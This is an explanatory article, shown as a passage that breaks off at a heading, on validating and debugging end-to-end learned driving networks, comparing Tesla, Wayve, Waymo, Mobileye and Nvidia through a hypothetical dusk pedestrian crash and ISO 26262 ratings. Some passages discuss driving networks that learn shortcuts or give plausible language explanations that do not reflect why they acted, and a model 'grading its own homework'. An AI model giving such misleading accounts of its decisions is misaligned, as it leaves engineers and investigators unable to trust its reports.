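# Validating, debugging and explaining crashes of an end-to-end learned driving policy

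## How an end-to-end driving network works, and what disappears with the modules

An end-to-end driving policy is a single neural network that turns camera video and other sensor readings into a planned path, or directly into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers train it as a whole, largely on recordings of people driving, and write no rules for it about lanes, traffic lights or pedestrians. Tesla has put such networks in its customers' cars since 2024 under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD), and the British company Wayve takes the same approach. For two decades before that, most self-driving projects used a modular system, with separate programs for perceiving the road, predicting what others will do, planning a path and following it. Engineers could read the outputs passed between these programs and used them to find out what had gone wrong, but a single network does not have to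 produce any such outputs.

### One frame through two designs

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb 35 metres ahead. One frame of video from the front camera captures the first step. The car needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, but it starts to brake with only 10 metres left and hits the pedestrian at roughly 26 km/h.

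In a modular system, the frame passes through a chain of programs, whose usual order Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. A sensing layer collects the frame and any radar or lidar (laser ranging) readings, and a localization layer places the car on a map. Perception detects the pedestrian and outputs a short record: class "pedestrian", a box around the figure, 35 metres ahead, moving at walking pace. Prediction uses the record to forecast where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecast to choose a path and a speed, and control converts those into brake pressure and steering angle.

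Each stage works only from what the previous stage passes on. This is convenient for engineers but sometimes makes the driving worse. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene, including context that the planner could have used. Later stages also inherit earlier mistakes, so a misread traffic light can lead to a wrong path. Engineers tune the detector to find objects in images and the planner to drive safely and comfortably, so a better detector score does not necessarily mean better driving.

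An end-to-end policy has none of these handovers. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that take in raw sensor data and produce a plan or control actions. Differentiable means that software can calculate how a small change to any number inside the program would change the output, which lets engineers train the whole program at once. The dusk frame enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer combines the values it receives using the network's weights, which are numbers set during training, and the last layer outputs the path or the commands. The dark shape has to affect the braking through these calculations, but no designer gave any particular number the meaning "pedestrian".

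Written as a function, the policy is

a = π(o; θ)

where o stands for the recent observations, θ for the weights and a for the action. In Tesla's case, as Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes it, o is video from eight cameras plus the navigation route, the car's speed and sound. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimates that 30 seconds of this comes to about two billion tokens (the pieces into which software cuts the input), and that the network must reduce them to two: the next steering angle and the next acceleration. Other designs put out a series of points for the car to follow and leave the pedals and steering to a conventional controller. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between the two. Direct commands tie the network more closely to one type of car.

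### How the weights get their values

The basic method is imitation. For each recorded moment the training software has the observations o and what the human driver did, call it h. It looks for the weights that make this quantity small:

L(θ) = average over the recordings of ℓ(π(o; θ), h)

Here ℓ measures the distance between the network's action and the driver's. The software repeatedly adjusts all the weights, moving each one slightly in the direction that reduces the average. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. The formula measures only how closely the network matches the driver, and has no term for pedestrians or collisions. If the network brakes a second late for someone at dusk, that raises ℓ on only a handful of frames.

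The modern form of end-to-end driving began at the chipmaker Nvidia in 2016, although a much smaller network called ALVINN had steered a vehicle in 1989. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in New Jersey, and paired each image with the driver's steering. They expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight is zero instead of infinity. Their network had nine layers and about 250,000 weights, and its loss was the mean squared difference between its value of 1/r and the driver's. If the driver followed a curve with a 50-metre radius (0.020) and the network put out 0.015, a radius of 67 metres, the squared error for that frame was 0.005 squared.

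A network trained only on good driving would slowly drift off the road, because a driver who stays in the lane supplies no examples of getting back into it. The Nvidia team therefore mounted extra cameras to the left and right, treated their images as views from a car out of position, and labeled each one with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds. They also distorted the images to simulate other shifts and rotations.

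To score the network, they ran it over about three hours and 100 miles of recorded routes in a simulator that shifted each new image to match the network's own steering, an early closed-loop test. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. Each intervention stood for six seconds of human driving:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

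If each takeover lasts six seconds, ten takeovers in ten minutes mean the network steered 90% of the time. On a typical drive on real roads, from Nvidia's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. That is one takeover about every five minutes, which was striking for a network with so little training but nowhere near good enough for a car with no driver. The network also controlled only the steering, so it could not have braked for the pedestrian.

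Bojarski and colleagues designed five layers to extract features from the image and three to act as a controller, but they noted that end-to-end training leaves no "clean break" between the two jobs. They also looked at the activity in the early layers and found the outline of an unpaved road, though nobody had labelled road edges for the network. A network of this kind can therefore contain features a person would recognise, but someone has to look for them, and they may not be there.

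An average over frames also weights events by how often they happen. At ten frames a second, 72 hours of driving is about 2.6 million frames, and a two-second encounter with a pedestrian at dusk supplies 20 of them. Nvidia's team had a mild version of this problem with bends, so it raised the share of curved road in the data to keep the network from favouring driving straight. Tesla does something similar on a much larger scale. Elluswamy says the fleet could supply 500 years of driving a day, nearly all of it dull, and Tesla keeps only what looks interesting, such as a school bus, a fire engine crossing or a near miss.

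Developers now usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning. The network drives in simulation, and the training software adjusts the weights to make actions that earn a higher reward more likely. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the reward represents goals such as larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions, and the simulated scenes can include dangerous events that are too rare or too risky to film. After this stage, the weights reflect both what human drivers did and what the designers chose to reward, so either could cause the car to brake late.

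### Tesla's version 12, and why a company would give up modules

Tesla took the method from research into ordinary traffic, releasing FSD version 12 to the first public testers in January 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted by Drive Tesla Canada, a single network trained on "millions of video clips" replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Fortune (2025) reported that highway driving stayed on the older code until the end of September 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 14's network was about 30 times the size of version 12's and also took in sound, which helps it detect sirens.

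In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that Tesla had worked on a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". But the engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. One of the talk's examples is a puddle on a two-way road. Swerving into the oncoming lane is normally bad and driving through a puddle is mildly bad, but the right choice depends on how far ahead the road is clear, so a fixed penalty for each option gets it wrong. In another clip, a car waits for a line of chickens to finish crossing, and in a third, a car backs up and goes around some geese that are standing still. The cue for whether to wait or go around is how the birds move their legs, and in the 2026 talk Elluswamy asked whether a modular team was supposed to build "a chicken leg detector" to pick it up.

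It's a good argument, because a box labelled "bird" leaves out the thing that mattered, and a box labelled "pedestrian" might too. But the company chose the clips itself, and they show what a network can do with the extra information, not how often it does so.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Much of the public argument about these networks arises because people use "end-to-end" for two different designs. In the strict sense, an end-to-end network maps pixels to controls with no intermediate output that a person can read, like Nvidia's in 2016. In the looser sense, engineers train the whole system together but keep parts with known functions and outputs that a person can inspect. The definition from Chen and colleagues covers both, and they state explicitly that an end-to-end system does not have to be one black box.

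Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses the looser design and criticizes the strict one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The training signal passes back through the whole model, which also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road in readable form. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, calls end-to-end a training strategy and not an architecture. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that "pure" end-to-end networks risk "black box failures". Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that such systems could not meet the company's safety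 bar at its scale of operation. These statements are consistent if "pure" refers to the strict design, but they come from a competitor of Tesla and Wayve.

Tesla's network is harder to classify. Elluswamy says that engineers can prompt it for the occupied space around the car, traffic lights, road edges, and even an explanation in plain language. Drivers can see some of this too. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, describes a display, new in November 2026, that redraws the street around the car and marks where it plans to turn or park. But Elluswamy says that only the control actions matter in the car, and that "everything else is auxiliary". Predicting these extra outputs during training may well improve the driving, but that doesn't make them a step in computing the control actions from the camera images.

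Where a readable output sits in the system matters more than whether it exists. In a classic modular system, the planner receives little besides the list of objects, so a pedestrian missing from the list plays no part in the decision. In Waymo's design, the later part of the network receives both the list and the embeddings. An engineer can test the earlier part by checking that the pedestrian is on the list, but cannot conclude that the later part relied on that entry. With a side output of the kind Elluswamy describes, the pedestrian could appear on the screen in good time while the braking depended on something else in the image. Understanding AI suspects that the companies' designs differ less than their marketing does, but outsiders cannot confirm this because Tesla publishes very little about its architecture.

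### The late braking, investigated twice

About 1.8 seconds passed between the pedestrian's first step and the car's first braking. At Tesla's rate of 36 frames a second, that is about 65 frames.

With a modular system, an engineer opens the log for those frames and checks each module's output in turn. Perception may not have detected the pedestrian until the car was 12 metres away, in which case the team needs more dusk footage or a better camera. Or perception may have detected the pedestrian from the start, but the prediction module wrongly forecast that they would wait at the kerb. The forecast may also have been right, but the planner kept the car at the same speed because its designers had penalised sudden braking too heavily. If the planner called for braking and the car did not slow, the fault is in the control module or the brakes.

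Real cases are messier than this. A detection that flickers on and off can cause a failure when the planner ignores brief detections, even if both modules met their own targets. Many modules are also neural networks, so tracing the fault to perception doesn't explain why it missed someone in a dark coat. The log still narrows the search for the cause a great deal.

With a strict end-to-end network, the engineer has the input video, the weights, and the output command. Running the frames through again should reproduce the late braking. The software can also record every value in every layer, but these values follow from the input and the weights, and they carry no labels. The engineer will want to know whether the network missed the pedestrian or registered the pedestrian and misjudged the danger. That question may have no answer, because the network has no point where perceiving stops and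 judging starts. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), a paper on planning for driving networks that also work with language, concludes that networks going straight from vision to action offer "no principled mechanism" for inspecting their reasoning. That is somewhat too strong for a network with Tesla's side outputs, which at least give the engineer hints.

### Validation, repair and explanation

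Validation would have meant showing, before release, that the car would brake in time. A modular team could have required perception to find an adult in dark clothing at 40 metres in a given light, and tested that part alone. A team with a single network can test only what the whole car does, in as many dusk scenes as it can film, stage or simulate. Either team would present its results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use includes the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A maker that limits its system to daylight therefore has to define when dusk begins.

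How much the safety case has to prove depends on who is responsible for watching the road. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain and handles its own failures there, with no human standing by. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the levels on the role the design gives each party, regardless of how well they perform it, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. The version of FSD that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2. The industry label "L2++" for such products is not an SAE level. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Tesla had removed the human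 safety monitors from its own Austin robotaxis by early 2026, according to Elluswamy, so the company now relies on its end-to-end approach both with and without a supervising driver. The driver of a supervised car had 1.8 seconds to notice the pedestrian and brake, but an empty car depended on the network alone to do this.

After the failure, the modular team can retrain perception on dusk footage, check it against the perception requirement and leave the planner's code alone, though it must still test how the two work together. In the single network, the weights that produced the late braking are also used for merging, parking and stopping at lights. Training the network to brake earlier at dusk could also make the car brake for shadows, or worsen behaviour that has no visible connection to pedestrians.

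Crash investigators, a court and the pedestrian's family will also want an explanation. From a modular system's log, they can learn that the pedestrian entered the object list at 12 metres. From a strict end-to-end network, they get the video and the commands, if the car saved them, and whatever explanation someone can reconstruct from the weights. If the car was operating at Level 2, they will also have to work out why the driver did not brake.

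## Three views of how such a network earns trust

Developers disagree about how to show, before release, that a network like the one in the dusk example is fit to drive. Tesla and Wayve rely mainly on measuring how the car behaves. Waymo and Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, want something outside the learned model to limit what the model can do. Nvidia, the Canadian company Waabi and, in part of its work, Wayve want the network to produce explanations that a person can check. The companies borrow a good deal from one another, and each holds a view that favours the product it sells.

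### Judging the network by how it drives

In the October 2025 talk at the computer vision conference ICCV, Elluswamy argued that no formula determines when a car should brake for an obstacle. Braking too early makes the car slow, braking too late and hard makes the passengers uncomfortable, and the right balance depends on the speed and the situation. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" in a post on X at the time and wrote that a system can learn human values from recordings of how people drive.

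If nobody can write down when a car should brake, a team can't check the network against a written rule. The team has to test the network in a great many situations and judge what it does. Elluswamy did not draw that conclusion in the talk, but it fits the way Tesla works.

One weakness in the argument is that people also drive badly. In June 2026 Elluswamy told another conference audience that some human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason". A network that copied everyone would learn those things too, so someone at Tesla has to choose which driving to copy and, in reinforcement learning, which results to reward. These choices are as much value judgements as a penalty written in code, and they are harder for outsiders to read than the code would be.

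Elluswamy's other main complaint about modules is that they handle uncertainty poorly. Suppose a detector is 60% sure that a dark shape is a person. A good planner would slow down a little, but only if it receives the 60%, along with every other uncertainty about the scene. Elluswamy called passing these uncertainties through a whole chain of programs "really hard", and said in June 2026 that it is technically possible but does not work well in practice. A single network can keep the uncertainty in its internal numbers until the last step. Its response time is also more predictable, because it does much the same amount of arithmetic on every frame, while branching programs can take longer on some frames than on others. Even the blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, which is mostly hostile to Tesla's approach, grants the point about timing.

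The most impressive evidence in the 2025 talk is a clip in which a car ahead loses its grip on a highway, spins into the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began braking before the other car had hit anything, at about 4 metres per second squared, more than half as hard as the emergency stop in the pedestrian example. The other car was then moving away from the Tesla's path, so a program that only extended its motion would not have slowed down. One clip can't show how often the network brakes like this for a car that is only changing lanes.

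Elluswamy also set out what makes such a network hard to build. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) printed a translation of the whole post, which groups the difficulties under the size of the input, interpretability and safety guarantees, and evaluation. Elluswamy's figure of two billion input tokens rounds up a simple multiplication:

7 cameras × 36 frames a second × 5 million pixels × 30 seconds ÷ 25 pixels per token ≈ 1.5 billion tokens

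Because a network receives so much input for each action, it can easily learn patterns that predict the driver's action without causing it. The June 2026 talk gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

Elluswamy conceded in the post that it can be difficult to find out why the car misbehaved, but said this is not a major problem in practice because engineers can read the network's side outputs. Elluswamy was more worried about evaluation. A network can do very well in an open-loop test, in which engineers compare its output with recorded driving and the output doesn't affect what it sees next, and still drive poorly once its actions do. Most fleet driving is dull, so a random sample of it is little help. Tesla's team instead assembles a balanced set of test situations, which Elluswamy described as very tedious work. The team also replays old failures in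 a world model, a learned simulator that generates the video that would follow from the car's actions. In one case, a driver had taken over because the car passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and in the replay the newer network gave the person more room.

In the June 2026 talk, Elluswamy raised the sceptic's question, "what is the proof?", and answered partly by claiming that, over more than 10 billion miles, driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. A human supervised nearly all of the FSD driving, so the figure measures the person and the network together. Elluswamy also acknowledged that a system can drive for a year without trouble and then have one failure that stops the whole program.

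Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, defends measurement on more general grounds. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he recalled hundreds of meetings in which people from the industry objected that such networks were unsafe or impossible to interpret. He thinks the complaint was reasonable five or ten years ago, but that engineers now have good tools for studying these networks. He also called it "naive" to expect any complex intelligent machine to be so transparent that an engineer can trace an action to a single line of code or a single cause.

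Wayve wants an architecture that copes with faults in its parts, together with a "behavioral safety case" that would rest on evidence of what the car does. Kendall does not claim that more data will remove every error. His best support for the approach is that the network's abilities carry over to new places. Wayve drove in more than 500 cities in 2025, and Kendall says that its measures of safety and comfort were almost the same in every country. Road signs, navigation and local rules caused more trouble. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance. Germany took less because the network had already learned to drive on the right. If this holds up, tests in some places are evidence about places nobody has tested. But Kendall gave no figures for the safety measure, and a measure that looks the same everywhere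 could still miss the rare events that matter most.

When asked what research the field still needs, Kendall first named measurement, which includes quantifying how these systems perform, finding regressions (situations that an old version handled and a new one fails) and building a simulator close enough to the real world. Elluswamy likewise ranks evaluation as the hardest of Tesla's problems. Their two companies most want to be judged by measured behaviour, but both consider their methods for measuring it unfinished.

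Tesla and Wayve both stand to gain commercially. Elluswamy told the June audience that Tesla's software runs on 1.3 million vehicles and that anyone without a Tesla "should definitely buy" one. Wayve licenses its software to carmakers. In 2026, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reported that Wayve had $1.5 billion in new funding and described plans for Uber to own and run robotaxis that use Wayve's software. The much smaller comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to existing cars, also trains its driving model end to end.

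### Putting limits around the network

Waymo objects that good average behaviour isn't enough when no human is there to catch the exception. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, offers no chance to hit refresh. In its August 2026 statement, Waymo therefore called an independent validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. This layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. A checker only has to recognise a bad path, which may be easier than driving well. Waymo's checker is itself partly learned, though, so some doubts about learned systems still apply.

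Tesla also has a form of cross-checking. In June 2026 Elluswamy explained that each car carries two chips, each with a copy of the network, and that one can take over if the other fails. This backup would not have helped the pedestrian at dusk, because two copies with the same weights and the same video would both have braked late.

Waymo's view draws on more than 200 million driverless miles. But Axios reported no figures from the company's own trials of pure end-to-end systems, so outsiders can't tell how far those systems fell short of its safety bar or how closely they resembled Tesla's or Wayve's. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start. In the same August statement, Waymo called the route from driver assistance to full autonomy "a false summit". By June 2026, according to Elluswamy, Tesla was running cars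 with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas. That shows the route can lead to a driverless service, but not that the service is as safe as Waymo's.

Mobileye has made the fullest technical case against relying on end-to-end learning alone, and its position has changed over time. *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023) requires transparency, controllability and a very long average time between failures, and concludes that the end-to-end approach is "neither necessary nor sufficient".

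Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate transparency with a residential street that has parked cars on both sides. Driving slowly is safer if a child runs out, but driving too slowly holds everyone up. Elluswamy would have the network learn this balance from human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want it made explicit so that society can influence it through regulation. The disagreement is partly political, and better engineering won't settle it. If a city wanted cars to pass schools at 20 km/h, that speed could be set directly in a hand-written planner. With a network that had learned its speed from other drivers, the city would have to ask the company to retrain it and then test whether the cars drove at the required speed.

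They used "controllability" to mean that engineers should be able to fix a repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the driving worse. They called end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in this respect, citing evidence that the chatbot model GPT-4 had got worse at some things as OpenAI tried to improve it. On performance, they pointed to a live demonstration by Elon Musk in which Tesla's software went about an hour between failures. The demonstration took place in 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so it is little evidence of how Tesla's cars perform now.

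The argument about rare events has aged better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, tried to work out how much data a network needs to learn them. Suppose that a rare scene makes up a share p of the training examples and that training takes T steps. The scene appears about pT times, and each time it moves the weights in a useful direction. Most of the other steps come from ordinary scenes in which several actions would be fine but the recording shows only one. Those steps push the weights about at random, and the random pushes add up slowly, to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of useful signal to noise is then

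pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the scene reliably only when this ratio is at least about one, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d p²)

A scene that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training. Real roads have a great many rare scenes, and the essay assumes that their frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2^β, 1/3^β and so on. To bring the share of unlearned scenes down to ε, the training then has to grow in proportion to

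1/ε^(2β/(β−1))

With β = 2, the exponent is 4, and halving the errors takes 16 times as much training. With β = 1.25, a heavier tail, the exponent is 10, and halving the errors takes about 1,000 times as much. Cutting errors a hundredfold with that exponent would take 10²⁰ times as much, more than any fleet could supply.

The derivation is sound for the case it describes, but that case differs considerably from Tesla's and Wayve's. It assumes a network with a single hidden layer, trained on scenes at their natural frequency. Tesla and Wayve both select unusual scenes for training, and by the same formula, raising a scene's share tenfold cuts the training needed to learn it a hundredfold. The derivation also allows the right answer for each rare scene to be independent of the others, so learning about a fallen cyclist would not help the network with a fallen motorcyclist. Kendall's central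 argument is that what a network learns from one driving scene does help it with related ones.

The essay also overstates the evidence from language models for such slow progress. It credits the "Chinchilla law", a formula for how language models improve with more data, with exponents below 0.1, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who published the law in 2022, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data. At that rate, a hundredfold cut in the part of the error that data can remove takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still enormous but far less than 10²⁰ times. Both exponents describe error in language models, not crash rates in driving.

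Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work". They argue against the hope that collecting more of the same data will be enough, and Kendall and Elluswamy agree on that point.

The companion essay makes a stronger point, about what an average can hide. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, imagine a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing traffic. If the network gets this scene wrong every time, the error barely changes its training score, because the scene is so rare. The average time between failures may look fine as well. Yet anyone who ends up in that position will meet a car that is certain to fail. The essay therefore proposes to train against the worst kind of scene:

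min over θ of max over s of the average of ℓ across variations of s

As before, θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the error, while s stands for a type of scene a person could name, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". Averaging within each type keeps a single mislabelled frame from dominating the training. To find the types, Mobileye built an AI agent called Meteor, which looks through failures and proposes what they have in common. In one example, Meteor suggested that a detector was missing people whose legs or heads were hidden, then searched for more footage with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and tested whether the failure came back.

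This is a good argument against judging a network by miles alone, but not against measurement. Checking each type of scene is also measurement, and Elluswamy's balanced test sets are an attempt at something similar. The argument also does not show that a checker would do better. If the checker's own sensors and software also fail to recognise the motorcyclist, nothing would cause it to reject the path.

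Mobileye now uses end-to-end learning inside a larger system. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate parts for sensing, planning and acting. A formal model called RSS contains some of the safety principles, so no network has to learn them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes end-to-end models as components of a system that the company designed for validation. General Motors has also adopted the label "compound AI", and GM's *Compound AI* (2026) presents the approach as a middle path between modules and pure end-to-end learning. Mobileye has sold its technology for more than 230 million vehicles. According to its *Autonomous Driving* page, it announced in June 2026 that it would set up its own robotaxi business, which makes it a direct competitor of Tesla and Waymo.

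Kendall has often heard this proposal from people who tell Wayve they want end-to-end AI with hard constraints or safety guarantees. Kendall answers that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds", or just adds cost and complexity. A checker that is too strict would brake for harmless things and waste what the network has learned, while one that is too lenient would let through the errors it was meant to stop. The August statement gives no figures for how often Waymo's checker steps in or how often it is right, so we can't tell whether Waymo has found a useful setting in between.

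### Asking the network for its reasons

A test shows what the car did in one scene. If engineers also knew why, they could say something about how it would behave in scenes they never tested. A car that stops at a closed road because it recognises the closure will probably stop at the next one too, even if the cones are a different colour. A car that stops because the car in front did passes the same test, but it may drive straight into the closure when there is no car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this second kind of behaviour shortcut learning and consider it rampant in driving networks. This is the best argument for finding out why a network acts as it does, and Elluswamy's worry about the tree branches supports the same conclusion.

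Nvidia uses this idea in its Alpamayo models, which output their reasoning in words along with a planned path. Nvidia released the models openly and sells the computers that run them. Techtime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye* explains that carmakers can build their own systems around Nvidia's platform, which threatens Mobileye's business of selling complete systems.

Kendall at first objected to working on language because a start-up should stay focused, but the team prevailed and Wayve began the work in 2021. It led to Lingo, a model that could drive, comment on its driving and answer questions about the risks it identified. Kendall sees several uses for language. Adding it to training gives the network more to learn from than images alone, and passengers could tell the car how they want it to drive. Engineers or regulators could also question the system about why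 it acted as it did, though Kendall presented the regulators' use only as something one could imagine. That use is also somewhat at odds with Kendall's remark that strict interpretability is naive. The remark is compatible with engineers treating the answers as clues to follow up, but not with a regulator taking them as proof.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, argues that a system can be both end-to-end and interpretable. Axios lists it with Tesla and Wayve among the companies that say their networks can reason in a humanlike way. Like Nvidia, Waabi would benefit if customers and regulators came to treat readable reasoning as a sign of safety.

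The need to respond in real time limits how any of these companies can use language. Waymo says that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too weak at judging space. Kendall said Wayve's language demonstrations had run outside the car, but the computer in its next development vehicle would be large enough to run the model on board. In a February 2026 talk, Elluswamy said engineers can attach reasoning to the network during training and detach it in the car, where the reasoning may stay implicit. Tesla has a smaller reasoning model running in version 14, according to the post that Wallstreetcn translated, and the 2025 talk describes the network as able to reason for longer when necessary.

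When a car has under two seconds to brake for a pedestrian, it will probably act without putting a reason into words. If someone asks for a reason afterwards, the network may give a plausible account of the scene that doesn't explain why it braked late. The same risk exists when the network gives its reason before acting, because it may produce a sensible sentence but choose its path for other reasons.

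Elluswamy is more confident than this. In the June 2026 example of a blocked road, the network outputs text concluding that it can't go straight and needs another route. Elluswamy said engineers can check such a trace to see whether the network understood the closure, and that this is how they can "make guarantees" about unusual situations. The trace is useful evidence that the network can recognise a closed road, but a guarantee would also need proof that this recognition controls the steering.

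### Where the views overlap

Waymo has moved much closer to its rivals. It once used separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, but now says that this "modular spaghetti" becomes impossible to maintain at scale. It prefers a few large models that learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors", a view close to Elluswamy's. Its system also includes a vision-language model for unusual situations. If a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, that model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Mobileye is adding something similar. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes a slower layer of reasoning above the part that makes immediate driving decisions.

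Waymo also relies on measurement, much of it done by a learned model called the "Critic". The Critic reviews millions of road miles a week, and tens of billions of simulated ones, for anything from a traffic violation to uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that without a strong Critic the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". However, Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model detects dark coats poorly at dusk, the car may brake late, the simulator may render the scene badly and the Critic may miss the problem. Human reviewers and real crash records are more independent of the foundation model.

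Wayve and Waabi also borrow from the other views. Wayve has advertised for a safety case engineer who would work independently of its engineering and product teams and challenge their work. This is independent checking by people before release, not by software in the car. Waabi is interested in readable reasoning but proposes to test its simulator by outcome. It recreates real scenes in detail and measures how far the vehicle's simulated path differs from the one it took on the road.

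With this much in common, the quarrel comes down to what each kind of evidence can prove. Six questions divide the companies:

- What do the safety standards require? Carmakers work to ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as built. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. If these demand a written requirement for when to brake, Elluswamy's claim that nobody can write one becomes a problem for Tesla.
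- How much can miles and simulation prove? Billions of supervised miles may say little about a car with no supervisor, and a learned simulator may share the network's blind spots.
- What does a checker add? Waymo needs it to catch errors that the driving model misses, without stopping the car for no reason. Kendall doubts that the gain is worth the complexity.
- Do repairs hold? Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected in 2023 that fixing one fault in a large network would bring out others. Elluswamy's reply, in June 2026, is that a network with enough capacity can learn from all the data at once and avoid this "whack-a-mole problem", though Tesla still needs good tests to catch any new faults before release.
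- Are the explanations true? An engineer who retrains a network because of a false explanation may fix something that was never broken.
- What does a crash record show? After the collision at dusk, investigators would need to know what the car saved, whether they can run the same version of the network again, and whether a reason that it gives later tells them anything about those 1.8 seconds.

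## Whether the safety standards can be met without written requirements

Elluswamy argues that nobody can write down exactly when a car should brake, yet carmakers work to safety standards that start from written requirements. These conflict less than they seem to, because a requirement doesn't have to describe good driving completely. In the dusk example, the pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead and the car needs 14 metres to stop, which leaves 21 metres, or 1.5 seconds of travel. An engineer can therefore write a requirement that hard braking begin within 1.5 seconds, and can test a car against it without knowing how the car works internally. The requirement doesn't specify how far to slow down for someone who is only standing at the kerb, and much of driving involves similar judgments.

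ISO 26262 calls for written requirements for every part of the software, and this is what an end-to-end network has the most trouble meeting. The newer standards focus more on the whole car, the training data and the argument that connects the evidence.

### ISO 26262 and the rating of a hazard

The current edition of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electronics and software, dates from 2018. A team following it lists the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rates each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in the situation. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan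 and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three scales in full.

A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development must be. Events with low ratings get "QM", for quality management, which means that the company's normal quality process is enough. As long as no rating is zero, adding the three numbers reproduces the table:

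S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM

Suppose the chip running the network freezes just as the pedestrian steps out, so no braking command reaches the brakes. A collision at 50 km/h can kill, so the severity is S3. Driving in town with people near the road is part of most trips, so a team would probably choose E4. If the team judges that a supervising driver could normally brake in time (C2), the three numbers add up to 9 and the event gets ASIL C. With nobody in the car, the team would naturally choose C3, and the event gets ASIL D.

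An end-to-end network causes few problems in this part of the standard. Engineers can show that the chips, memory and power supply have backups, as they would for any other software. They can also break links in the network or change weights at random to see how well the car still drives. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) lists this test among those that carry over to learned software.

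But nothing breaks in the dusk example, where the chips work and the network computes what its weights specify. Salay and colleagues count a poor training set as a fault, so a team could treat the late braking as a development error under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues take the more usual view that ISO 26262 covers hardware and software failures, while ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in what an AI system can do.

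### Controllability when a person supervises

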